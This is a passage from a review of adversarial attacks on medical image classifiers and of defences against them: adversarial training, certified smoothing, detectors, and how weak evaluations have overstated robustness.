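| Probability of disease, altered image | 60% | 70% |
| Ordinary loss | 0.105 | 0.288 |
| KL divergence | 0.311 | 0.006 |
| Total if *β* = 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
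| Total if *β* = 6 | 1.97 | 0.33 |

When *β* is 0.5, training favours network A, which is more confident about the original image, and when *β* is 6, it favours network B, which is less confident but hardly changes its answer. A higher *β* therefore makes the network more stable but worsens its performance on ordinary images.

The KL term does not use the correct diagnosis, so the stability it encourages is valuable only if the network is already mostly right. If a network classifies a cancer as benign with the same confidence before and after the attack, the term is zero, and only the ordinary loss penalises the mistake.

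### How much protection to expect

Adversarial training reduces the damage from an attack but rarely comes close to eliminating it. Mądry and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs in ten classes. On unaltered photographs, an ordinary network was 95.2% accurate and the adversarially trained one was 87.3% accurate. Under a white-box PGD attack with a budget of eight grey levels, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 45.8%. They called this robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory".

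Attacks transferred from another network did much less harm. Accuracy was 64.2% when the attacker made the adversarial examples on a separately trained copy of the hardened network, and 86.0%, almost the same as with no attack, when the copy had ordinary training. A hardened network apparently relies on different patterns from an ordinary one, so an attacker would need a hardened copy to do much harm.

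The network's size also mattered. Mądry and colleagues found that some small networks gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD, although ordinary training had worked on them. They explain that a boundary that keeps every permitted change to an image on the correct side has to be more complicated than one that only separates the original images. The earlier advice to choose the simplest of several models with similar clean accuracy may therefore suit ordinary training, but adversarial training needs extra capacity.

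### Results on retinal, skin and cancer images

*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, cites an early experiment on CT scans, mammograms and MRI scans. An attack that changed pixel values by 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about one grey level, lowered accuracy to 25.6% for CT, 23.9% for mammography and 6.4% for MRI.

The networks classified lung nodules, breast lesions and brain lesions as cancerous or not, with accuracies of 75.4%, 76.4% and 93.6% before the attack. For each type of image, the accuracies before and after the attack add up to within about one point of 100%. This would happen if the attack had reversed nearly every answer, including the wrong ones. If it had reversed only the correct answers, accuracy would have fallen close to zero.

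The researchers then retrained the networks on batches that were half ordinary images and half PGD examples. Accuracy under attack rose by as much as 43 percentage points for CT, 36 for mammography and 73 for MRI, but the gains shrank as the attacks became stronger. When the perturbations allowed in training were too large, the networks stopped learning and did badly on ordinary images too. According to the review, adversarial training helps only partly and rarely restores the original performance.

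Dong and colleagues made a fuller comparison by testing several training methods on the same networks. They trained the networks with a budget of 8/255 and attacked them using AutoAttack, the standard combination of strong attacks. The table gives accuracy for ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on tasks with two possible answers.

| Images and training | Unaltered | Attack at 1/255 | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
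|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, ordinary | 71.3% | 12.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Retina, standard adversarial | 58.8% | 57.5% | 52.3% | 42.1% |
| Retina, TRADES | 62.1% | 58.3% | 46.3% | 25.4% |
| Skin, ordinary | 64.9% | 36.9% | 8.4% | 1.6% |
| Skin, standard adversarial | 61.2% | 57.9% | 48.4% | 34.8% |
| Skin, TRADES | 62.3% | 58.0% | 41.5% | 18.9% |

The improvement is large, but these are poor diagnostic models. On a question with two possible answers, software that ignores the image and always gives the more common answer scores at least 50%, and no attack on the image can change its output. The adversarially trained retinal network scored 58.8% on unaltered photographs, which is not far above 50%. A variant called MART looks the most robust on retinal images, with 49.2% under the strongest attack, but it scored only 55.0% with no attack. Some of this apparent robustness may come from the networks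 making little use of the image. The retinal networks were trained on only 960 photographs, which may be too few for adversarial training.

Larger networks did better, as Mądry and colleagues had also found. On a version of the retinal task with more than two classes, a small network, MobileNetV2, reached 24.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 after standard adversarial training, while the much larger Wide-ResNet-28-10 reached 41.5%. After ordinary training, both scored zero under the same attack.

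Whether standard adversarial training or TRADES did better also depended on the network. With ResNet-18, the standard method did much better on this task, scoring 28.3% to TRADES's 12.5%. With Wide-ResNet and MobileNetV2, TRADES was slightly ahead, at 42.8% and 25.0% respectively. The survey's conclusion that the standard method is more robust than TRADES on medical images therefore holds for ResNet-18 but not in general.

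Adversarially trained networks lost very little accuracy under transferred attacks. Dong and colleagues made adversarial examples on MobileNetV2 and tested them on ResNet-18, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. On the two-class retinal task, accuracy under this attack was 10.4% after ordinary training and 55.8% after adversarial training, three percentage points below the adversarially trained network's accuracy on unaltered images. Few outsiders could obtain a manufacturer's model parameters, so resistance to transferred attacks may be the most useful gain in practice.

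The results for chest X-rays are harder to call a success. The task was to detect several diseases at once, and the measure was the AUROC:

| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training at 4/255 | Adversarial training at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.710 | 0.736 | 0.714 |
| PGD at 1/255 | 0.233 | 0.659 | 0.671 |
| PGD at 4/255 | 0.140 | 0.517 | 0.531 |
| PGD at 8/255 | 0.117 | 0.304 | 0.355 |

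The adversarially trained networks kept most of their ability to rank patients when an attack changed the image by one grey level. They were little better than chance at four levels, and at eight they ranked patients in the wrong order more often than not, even though one of them had been trained against attacks of that size.

### Training for attack and changed contrast together

A model that withstands PGD may still fail on images from a differently adjusted machine. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, tried to address both problems with a method they call RTDA. Its loss also has two terms:

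*L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*\*), *y*) + *λ* · JSD(*f*(*x*), *f*(*g*(*x*)), *f*(*x* + *δ*\*))

Here *δ*\* is the perturbation that PGD finds, and *g*(*x*) is a copy of the image altered in ordinary ways, including a change of contrast. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the network's three outputs are from their average, and *λ* sets its weight. TRADES trains the network to predict the correct label from the original image, while RTDA uses the attacked image.

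The researchers tested RTDA on 6,432 chest X-rays, 9,173 mammograms and 3,119 frames from lung ultrasound videos. They trained with seven-step PGD, tested with 20-step PGD and trained five models for each method.

On mammograms, RTDA was the most robust method over most of the range of attack strengths. On X-rays, standard adversarial training was 3 to 5 percentage points better than RTDA under strong attacks. It was also better on ultrasound, although RTDA still scored above 70% under the strongest attack. An earlier method that combined adversarial training with altered images fell to about 30%.

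The X-ray and ultrasound models with only standard adversarial training were sensitive to a change in contrast. In the study of nonrobust features, however, adversarially trained networks usually performed better on images with everyday faults. Protection against attack may therefore extend to only some faults. RTDA handled the contrast change better, but its training included the same kind of change used in the test, so the result doesn't show that it would work with an unfamiliar scanner.

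It seems surprising that the ordinary mammogram model stayed above 50% accuracy until the budget reached 5, and that standard adversarial training added no more than 5 points at most budgets. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues suggest that high-resolution images are harder to attack, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that attacks on larger images needed a smaller average change per pixel.

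The difference may come from how the researchers measured the budget. They appear to have limited the total change to an image (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), not the change to any one pixel, and a fixed total budget makes large images look more resistant to attack than they are. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attack spreads evenly over the image, a budget of 5 allows a change of only about 1.2 grey levels per pixel on a mammogram of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, but about 5.7 on an X-ray of 225 by 225 pixels.

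### Outlining, locating and answering questions

Some of the clearest gains came in segmentation, in which a network outlines a structure instead of naming a disease. Dong and colleagues measured performance with the Dice coefficient, which is 1 when the network's outline matches the correct one exactly and 0 when they do not overlap. Under PGD at 8/255, the coefficient for skin lesions was 0.14 after ordinary training and 0.69 after adversarial training. For lungs on X-rays, it rose from 0.25 to 0.86. On unaltered images, the adversarially trained networks did almost as well as the ordinary ones. Outlines depend largely on visible edges, which a faint perturbation cannot easily move, so the networks may have had to sacrifice less accuracy to resist attacks.

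Balli and colleagues trained a network that judges the quality of CT images. Hospitals want to use as little radiation as possible, so they need to know how low the dose can go before small objects become hard to see. The network imitates people who look for a cylinder 3 to 7 mm wide in scans of a plastic block. It estimates where the cylinder is and how confident a person would be, on a scale from 0 to 3, that one is present.

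The researchers used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change to an image that alters the network's answer. The attack changed the confidence rating for 52% of images before adversarial training and 7% afterwards. When the training also covered attacks on the location, the figure was 13%. The network performed its ordinary task as well as before.

That is a big improvement, but the attack may have been weak. The paper notes that adversarial examples can succeed almost 100% of the time even against leading networks, and a much cruder single-step attack succeeded 75% of the time against this one. The network produces a single number, which the researchers had to convert into scores for four answers to use the Carlini–Wagner attack. This conversion may have made the attack's search less effective.

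The hardened network resisted the single-step attack almost completely up to a budget of 0.01, but at a budget of about 0.1 the attack still succeeded on about 60% of images. Because all the scans were of plastic, the experiment doesn't show how a network trained on scans of patients would respond.

*SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025) applied adversarial training to a vision-language model, using almost 89,000 pairs of images and multiple-choice questions that covered eight kinds of medical image. The researchers trained one version of the model to write out its reasoning before answering. They first showed it correct answers with reasoning, then used reinforcement learning, in which another model scored the quality of its reasoning. They ran PGD in both stages.

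| Model | Unaltered images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Before any medical training | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary medical training, with reasoning | 94.3% | 25.1% |
| Adversarial medical training, with reasoning | 91.5% | 84.5% |
| Adversarial medical training, answer only | 92.8% | 82.3% |

Adversarial training raised the reasoning version's accuracy under PGD attacks by 59 percentage points and lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by less than three points. It also lengthened training by a third, from 144 to 192 hours for each kind of image on 16 powerful processors.

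It is hard to tell how strong the attack was. The researchers trained with a budget of 0.01, applied to the model's input embeddings (the numbers it converts its input into) rather than to the pixels, and they do not state the budget for the test. PGD usually brings an undefended classifier's accuracy close to zero, but here the undefended model scored 25%, about what guessing would achieve on questions with four options. The paper also does not explain why the same model lost much less accuracy under attack before its medical training. The result is promising, but it does not show that the model would keep 84% of its answers under a stronger attack.

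Pramana and colleagues also conclude that explicit reasoning makes the model more robust, but their evidence is weak. The two hardened versions differed by only about two points, and the reasoning version had received an extra stage of training.

### Did the tests attack the defences hard enough?

None of these results comes from an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Dong and colleagues' benchmark uses standard attacks, though they call for adaptive ones in future tests. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues tested with PGD, the kind of attack they had used in training. Balli and colleagues adapted standard attacks to the format of their network's output, not to its defence. Pramana and colleagues acknowledge not testing the Carlini–Wagner attack, attacks on the question text or attacks aimed at the model's reasoning.

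This gap matters less for adversarial training than for many other defences, because adversarial training doesn't add a filter for the attacker to get around, and a white-box PGD attack already uses the hardened network's gradient. It matters more for *SafeMed-R1*, because the model's answer depends on a chain of written reasoning that an attacker could target directly.

AutoAttack, a varied set of standard attacks, can expose weaknesses that PGD misses. For standard adversarial training on the two-class retinal task, Dong and colleagues found almost the same accuracy under PGD (43.3%) as under AutoAttack (42.1%). But for HAT, another training method, accuracy on the multi-class task was 11.3% under PGD and only 1.7% under AutoAttack. A study that used PGD alone would have overstated HAT's accuracy under attack nearly sevenfold.

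### Could another design do without it?

Adversarial training would be less necessary if some networks resisted attack by design. One candidate is the vision transformer, which divides an image into small squares and uses a mechanism called attention to relate every square to every other. *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues, 2022) examined whether vision transformers resist attacks on pathology slides. This matters in pathology because many of the newest general-purpose models are vision transformers.

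Relying on a vision transformer's design alone for protection is risky. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* notes that attention gives attackers an additional weakness to exploit, because changing one square of an image can affect how the network interprets all the others. Researchers have already built effective attacks on vision transformers by exploiting this weakness. A transformer that withstands an attack developed for convolutional networks may therefore fail under one developed for transformers.

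Adversarial training did not fully protect a transformer either. Dong and colleagues adversarially trained a vision-language model with a transformer image encoder on one collection of chest X-rays and tested it on three others. Under PGD, the best of three training methods gave AUROCs of 0.54, 0.69 and 0.51. Two of these figures are close to chance, although the survey concludes that the protection carries over well to new collections. The survey gives no results for the same model without adversarial training, so the size of the gain is unknown.

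## What does adversarial training cost, and where does its protection end?

Adversarially trained networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary networks do. A clinic that used one would face these extra mistakes every day, even if nobody ever attacked it. The protection would weaken if an attacker made larger changes to an image than the developers had trained for, or changes of another kind.

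### Why robustness can cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that for some tasks no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust. Their example is an artificial two-class task. One strong feature points to the correct class in 95% of cases. A very large number of weak features are each barely better than a coin toss, but their average points to the correct class more than 99% of the time. The attacker may shift every feature by an amount too small to matter for the strong feature but large enough to make the weak features look like those of the other class.

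The strong feature is misleading in 5% of cases. A classifier that is right 99% of the time can be wrong in only 1% of all cases, so it must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of the cases where the strong one is misleading. If an attacker reverses the weak features when the strong one is correct, the inputs conflict in the same way, so the classifier still follows the weak features at least four-fifths of the time, and now they are wrong. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%.

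In this task, robust accuracy cannot exceed 19 times the clean error rate. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can therefore reach at most 76% under attack, while one that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without an attack. More training data would not help, because the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is inherent in the task.

The theorem applies to a real diagnosis only where faint patterns add information that the visible signs lack. If a specialist could be right 99% of the time from visible signs alone, a network could in principle use the same signs and be both accurate and robust.

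### How much accuracy do networks lose?

Papers on adversarial training usually report the hardened network's clean and robust accuracy, but rarely the clean accuracy of a similar network with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides this baseline for 186 hardened models from RobustBench (*A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*), a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack. The fairest comparison matches each model with an ordinary network of the same or a closely related design.

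| Images and budget | Hardened models | Their average clean accuracy | Average loss, all matches | Average loss, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, total change of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 66.6% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 73.1% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |

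CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes instead of ten. In the second row, the limit is on the total change to the image (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), which at this size is a weaker threat.

A few adversarially trained models beat their matched ordinary networks, but by at most 0.4 points. Average losses are larger when the comparison is with the best ordinary model of any design, ranging from 7.7 to 29.5 points, but part of that difference comes from the design rather than the training.

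The matched figures are approximate. About half of the matches use a related design because Bunzel found no published result for the exact one, and the ordinary accuracies come from papers with different training methods. About a quarter of the hardened CIFAR-10 models had extra training images, so adversarial training may reduce ordinary accuracy in those models by more than the figures show.

All of these images are everyday photographs. The losses on medical images described earlier are similar, at 2 to 12 points in the study of nonrobust features and 12.5 points for the small retinal network that Dong and colleagues trained.

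### What five points would mean in screening

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, 1% of whom have the disease, and the software finds 90% of the cases. If adversarial training lowers the software's specificity from 95% to 90%, the results change as follows.

| | Specificity 95% | Specificity 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 90 | 90 |
| Cases missed | 10 | 10 |
| False alarms | 495 | 990 |
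| Share of positive results that are correct | 15.4% | 8.3% |

The adversarially trained software produces 495 more false alarms, and specialists would need to examine 12 people to find one case, instead of six or seven. Accuracy falls by five percentage points, which is less than the average loss in three of the four rows from *VanillaBench*.

The developers could raise the threshold to bring specificity back to 95%, but the software would then miss more disease. If sensitivity fell by five points instead, five more of the 100 people with the disease would get a negative result. That is far fewer than 495, but each of these errors is probably more serious.

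### Why do some studies find no loss?

Some of the medical studies described earlier found little or no loss, including Balli and colleagues' CT experiment and Dong and colleagues' tests on outlining and on chest X-rays.

The perturbation budget explains some of the variation. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained the same network, ResNet-18, with five different budgets and tested each version against PGD at all five. These are its accuracies on CIFAR-10:

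| Budget in training | Unaltered | Attack at 1/255 | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 57.9% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 85.8% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 28.7% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |

Training at 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by two points, and training at 8/255 lowered it by 11. On Tiny-ImageNet, another set of everyday photographs, training at 1/255 lowered it by only 0.2 points. A study that trained with small perturbations could therefore accurately report almost no loss.

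Hardening reduces the total number of errors only if attacks are common enough. The network trained at 8/255 gained 43 points on images attacked at that strength and lost 11 on the rest, so it would make fewer errors overall only if attackers altered more than about one image in five. For training and attacks at 1/255, the threshold is about one in 15. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but a hospital might reasonably accept more everyday errors to prevent a few that an attacker had chosen for their harm.

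The accuracy loss from adversarial training also depends on the task. With the same network and a perturbation budget of 8/255, accuracy fell by 11 points on CIFAR-10 and by 20 on CIFAR-100, which requires finer distinctions. Segmentation may be easier because it can rely on visible edges.

The small size of many medical collections could also explain some of the favourable results. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when there are few training images, because the altered copies act as additional examples. The benefit was clearest for handwritten digits and disappeared as they added more data. Collection size does not explain the loss on retinal photographs, where the training collection was also small.

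Finally, the attack may have been too weak. A weak attack during training hardly changes the network, so clean accuracy stays high, and a weak attack during testing makes the network look robust. The earlier doubts about the attacks on Balli and colleagues' network and on *SafeMed-R1* therefore also apply to their small losses of clean accuracy. Budget and task are the explanations with the best evidence, but a claim of high robustness with no loss of clean accuracy should be tested with a stronger attack before anyone relies on it.

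Some of the loss in clean accuracy may be avoidable. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images close to the boundary between two classes. Weakening the attack on these images during training affected clean accuracy but hardly changed the network's robustness. They conclude that standard adversarial training loses accuracy unnecessarily on these images, and report that their own method balances accuracy and robustness better than 14 recent alternatives.

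Hou and Liu built a single network that adjusts itself to a stated attack strength. On CIFAR-10 it scored 93.9% on unaltered images and 45.2% on images attacked at a strength of 8/255, better on both than the network trained only at 8/255. But a clinic would not normally know how strong an attack to expect. On Tiny-ImageNet, with a larger network, the method scored only 21.8% at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for ordinary adversarial training at that strength.

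### Changes that the training did not cover

In Hou and Liu's table, the network trained at 1/255 scored 86.8% against attacks of that size but only 20.5% against attacks at 8/255. Developers who train against small changes to preserve accuracy on unaltered images are therefore relying on attackers not to make larger ones.

**Other kinds of small change.** A perturbation budget limits how much each pixel can change, but an attacker may instead change a few pixels a lot. An adversarial patch is an extreme example. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that training only against changes with a per-pixel limit gives limited robustness to changes measured in other ways. Rotating or slightly warping an image also falls outside the budget, although a clinician would barely notice.

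**Lesions added or removed.** Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer when the visible content of an image stays the same. If someone paints a convincing tumour into a CT scan, the visible content changes, and a network that reports a tumour has read the image correctly. Adversarial training cannot fix this error, whatever perturbation budget it uses, because the error is in the image itself.

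A large perturbation budget can harm training by making labels wrong. On a 12-bit CT scan, a budget of 8/255 is about 128 gray levels, enough for an attack to erase a lesion that differs from the surrounding tissue by 50 levels. An attack could also add such a lesion to a healthy scan, and the network would then learn to classify the lesion as healthy.

**Distribution shift.** Adversarial training controls how the network responds to images close to those it was trained on. Wang and colleagues describe this as building a protected region around each training image, and argue that an unfamiliar image may fall into the gaps between regions. Images from a new scanner could well fall into these gaps. The mixed results on everyday faults described earlier don't establish whether the protection extends to such images, so a developer would still have to test the hardened network on the new scanner.

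### How weak tests have overstated defences

Most of the proposed defences that seemed stronger than adversarial training failed under closer examination. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted by a leading machine learning conference in 2018, all presented as resistant to attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they hid the slopes that an attack such as PGD follows but did not remove the adversarial examples.

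Suppose software rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the network analyses the image. A slight change usually doesn't alter a pixel's rounded value, so the calculated gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The network looks robust, but a change that pushes enough pixels over a rounding threshold can still fool it.

The researchers got around such defences by keeping the rounding when they calculated the network's answer and ignoring it when they calculated the gradient. This gradient is only approximate, but it is good enough over many steps. Other defences changed the image at random before analysing it, so the researchers averaged the gradient over many random versions. Their attacks reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven defences and to 55% for the other. In contrast, Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on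 CIFAR-10, close to what its inventors had claimed.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is not working properly:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
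- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

The first of these signs appeared in Balli and colleagues' CT experiment, where a crude one-step attack did better than the Carlini–Wagner attack.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can pass all five checks without being robust, and that researchers had started to treat the list as a sufficient test. They were mainly concerned with defences that add random noise inside the network.

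PGD can also fail when nobody has tried to hide the gradient. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that two common reasons are a badly chosen step size and an overconfident network. If a network gives the correct class a probability extremely close to 1, the computer rounds the gradient to zero. In one CIFAR-10 model, this happened for almost every input value. Dividing the model's internal scores by a constant left all its decisions unchanged but restored the gradient, which made the attack far more successful.

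AutoAttack, designed to avoid such failures, combines two improved versions of PGD, which adjust their own step size, with an attack that searches for the smallest successful change and a black-box attack that does not use gradients. In tests on more than 50 models from 35 papers, a version that needed slightly more computation found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for every model but one. For 13 models, it was more than 10% lower.

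AutoAttack needs some adaptation for medical models that only separate diseased from healthy. One of its versions of PGD uses a formula that includes the network's third- and fourth-highest class scores, but these models have only two classes. Anyone testing such a model has to replace that part and should report how they did it.

### What a sound test requires

Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence. It is a fixed set of attacks, so a defence may block all of them and still fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed to break that particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke 13 published defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. No single method worked on all 13, and they concluded that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

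Even strong standard tests miss some attacks that would succeed. *VanillaBench* and most other studies limit how much each pixel can change, but *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares attacks that may alter only a few pixels, usually 20 of the 1,024 in a CIFAR-10 photograph. Across 13 tests, most of them on hardened networks, a new attack succeeded in 455 cases where the standard set of attacks had failed. The standard set succeeded in 263 cases where the new attack had failed, so using either alone would have overstated robustness.

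A sound test of a diagnostic model would include several different attacks and count an image as a failure if any of them succeeds. At least one attack should be adaptive, ideally designed by someone motivated to break the defence. The testers should increase the perturbation budget until accuracy falls to zero, which shows that the attack works, and state the pixel scale so others can tell how large the changes were. They should also report the clean accuracy of a matched network trained normally. In medicine, sensitivity and specificity under attack are more informative than accuracy, because an attacker may care about only one kind of error.

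Applying this advice still takes judgement. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) contains a longer checklist but describes the items as neither necessary nor sufficient. Evaluation is difficult because one working attack is enough to defeat a defence, so the defender has to show that there are none.

### Would more data and computing power be enough?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked why adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, was still so low after years of work (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*). Ordinary networks classify almost all of the photographs correctly, but the best robust accuracy at 8/255 was then 71%.

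They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million artificial photographs of varying quality. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack. With perfect training images, one of them is:

*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training images. Increasing either reduces its own term towards zero, with diminishing returns. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. The researchers estimated the other values (*A*, *B*, α and β) from their experiments.

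The formulas helped the researchers divide computing power better between network size and data. Their best network, trained on 500 million images, reached 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% clean accuracy. But the formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time. That is at least a hundred million times the computation used for their best network, so the estimate is a very long extrapolation.

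To find out where the ceiling comes from, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked photographs that their best network had misclassified. If people classified all the other photographs correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of these misclassified photographs invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or made it look like a different object. Excluding the invalid photographs raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5%.

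The ceiling therefore comes partly from a flaw in the test, which counts some answers as wrong even though people would give them too. The ceiling is still an estimate from one collection of tiny photographs, one budget and three raters who knew the purpose of the study. The figure for medical images could be higher or lower, and may well be lower where a diagnosis depends on a faint lesion, because a smaller change could make the original label wrong.

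Progress since then has been slow. When Bunzel compiled *VanillaBench* in 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 75.3% against perturbations of up to 8/255 and a clean accuracy of 93.6%. The leading ImageNet model had a robust accuracy of 62.1% against perturbations of up to 4/255 and a clean accuracy of 78.8%. The newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024, so unlisted models may do better.

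These results are well above the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues achieved on CIFAR-10 in 2017. But they required enormous collections of real or artificial training images, and the best network still fails on about a quarter of the attacked photographs. A developer with a few thousand labelled retinal images is unlikely to match them.

### Randomised smoothing, a guarantee instead of a test

Every result so far depends on the attacks that researchers tried. Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee instead. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, make many copies of an image, add different random noise to each, and run an ordinary network on every copy. The most common answer becomes the diagnosis.

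The guarantee comes from the overlap between clouds of noisy copies. If an attacker shifts the original image slightly, all the noisy copies shift by the same amount, but most of the new copies are ones that could also have arisen from the original. The vote can therefore change only gradually. Cohen and colleagues proved that the winning answer stays the same for any change smaller than the certified radius:

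*R* = (*σ*/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

Here *σ* is the strength of the noise, *p*A is the probability that the network gives the winning answer for a noisy copy, and *p*B is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The radius limits the total change to the image, measured as in the second row of the table from *VanillaBench*.

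Suppose *σ* is 0.25 and the network answers "disease" for 99% of the noisy copies and "healthy" for 1%. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the radius is 0.125 × 4.66, or about 0.58. The worst change of size 0.25 could lower the vote for disease from 99% to 91%, and the worst change of size 0.5 could lower it to 63%. A change would have to reach about 0.58 to lower it to 50%.

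A radius of 0.58 would cover a change of up to 148 grey levels to a single input. But if an attacker spreads the change evenly over the 150,528 inputs of a 224 by 224 colour image, it would cover only about 0.4 of a level per input. PGD attacks on undefended medical networks succeed by changing each input by at most about one level, so this guarantee would not rule out even such faint attacks.

More noise gives a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues report these results for ImageNet, choosing the best noise level for each radius. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the system classifies correctly with a guarantee of at least that radius.

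| Certified radius | Equivalent if spread evenly | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 grey levels | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 grey levels | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 1.3 grey levels | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 2.0 grey levels | 44% | 12% |

The noise is much stronger than the attacks it protects against. At a strength of 0.25, a typical pixel value changes by about 64 grey levels, which could hide a small haemorrhage as easily as an adversarial pattern. Developers have to train the network on noisy images before it can classify them. Larger images tolerate more noise because the eye and the network can average it out over more pixels, so high-resolution scans might do somewhat better than these photographs.

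Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds, because the software had to classify 100,000 noisy copies to estimate the probabilities reliably. At that speed, 10,000 screening images would take almost 13 days, though newer processors would be faster. A prediction without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the system then declined to answer for 12% of the photographs. An attacker could also push the vote among the copies close to a tie, making the system decline far more often.

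The certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, because it depends on a random sample of copies. It guarantees only that the answer is stable. If the network classifies a cancer as benign in 99% of the noisy copies, the software will certify that mistake with the same radius as a correct diagnosis.

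## Can software recognise an altered image before it is diagnosed?

Adversarial training and randomised smoothing aim to make a network give the right answer even when someone has altered the image. Software can also try to catch the altered image before anyone acts on the answer. It can infer an alteration from how the diagnostic model responds to the image, a method that works on any image but is a statistical guess. Or it can check that the file is identical to the one the scanner produced, which is close to certain but covers only changes made after the scanner finished with the file.

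### How a detector uses a network's internal features

A network processes an image in layers, and its last layer computes the diagnosis from a fairly short list of numbers called deep features. The list had 128 numbers in the networks that Ma and colleagues attacked. The last layer uses nothing else, so an attack must change some of these numbers to reverse the diagnosis. A detector is a second model, often a simple one, that uses these numbers to estimate whether someone has altered the image.

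Suppose an attack makes the network classify a healthy retina as diseased. The features are now on the diseased side of the boundary, but they may not resemble those of any real diseased retina. One measure of resemblance is kernel density:

density(*x*) = average over *i* of exp(−‖*z*(*x*) − *z*(*x*ᵢ)‖² / *σ*²)

Here *z*(*x*) is the list of features for the image, and the *x*ᵢ are training images with the diagnosis that the network has just given. The double bars denote the distance between two lists, and *σ* sets how quickly a training image's contribution to the average falls with distance. A training image at a distance of half *σ* contributes 0.78, while one at three times *σ* contributes about 0.0001. If the density is very low, hardly any training images with that diagnosis have similar features, which is a reason to suspect that the image has been altered.

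In 2019, Ma's team made adversarial examples from test images that their networks had classified correctly. They trained detectors on about four-fifths of the images and tested them on the rest. Besides kernel density, they tried a classifier on the raw features, another on coarsely rounded features, and local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure based on the distances to an image's nearest neighbours in each layer. The table gives each detector's lowest AUROC across the four attacks for telling altered images from unaltered ones.

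| Detector | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Raw deep features | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Rounded deep features | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.65 |

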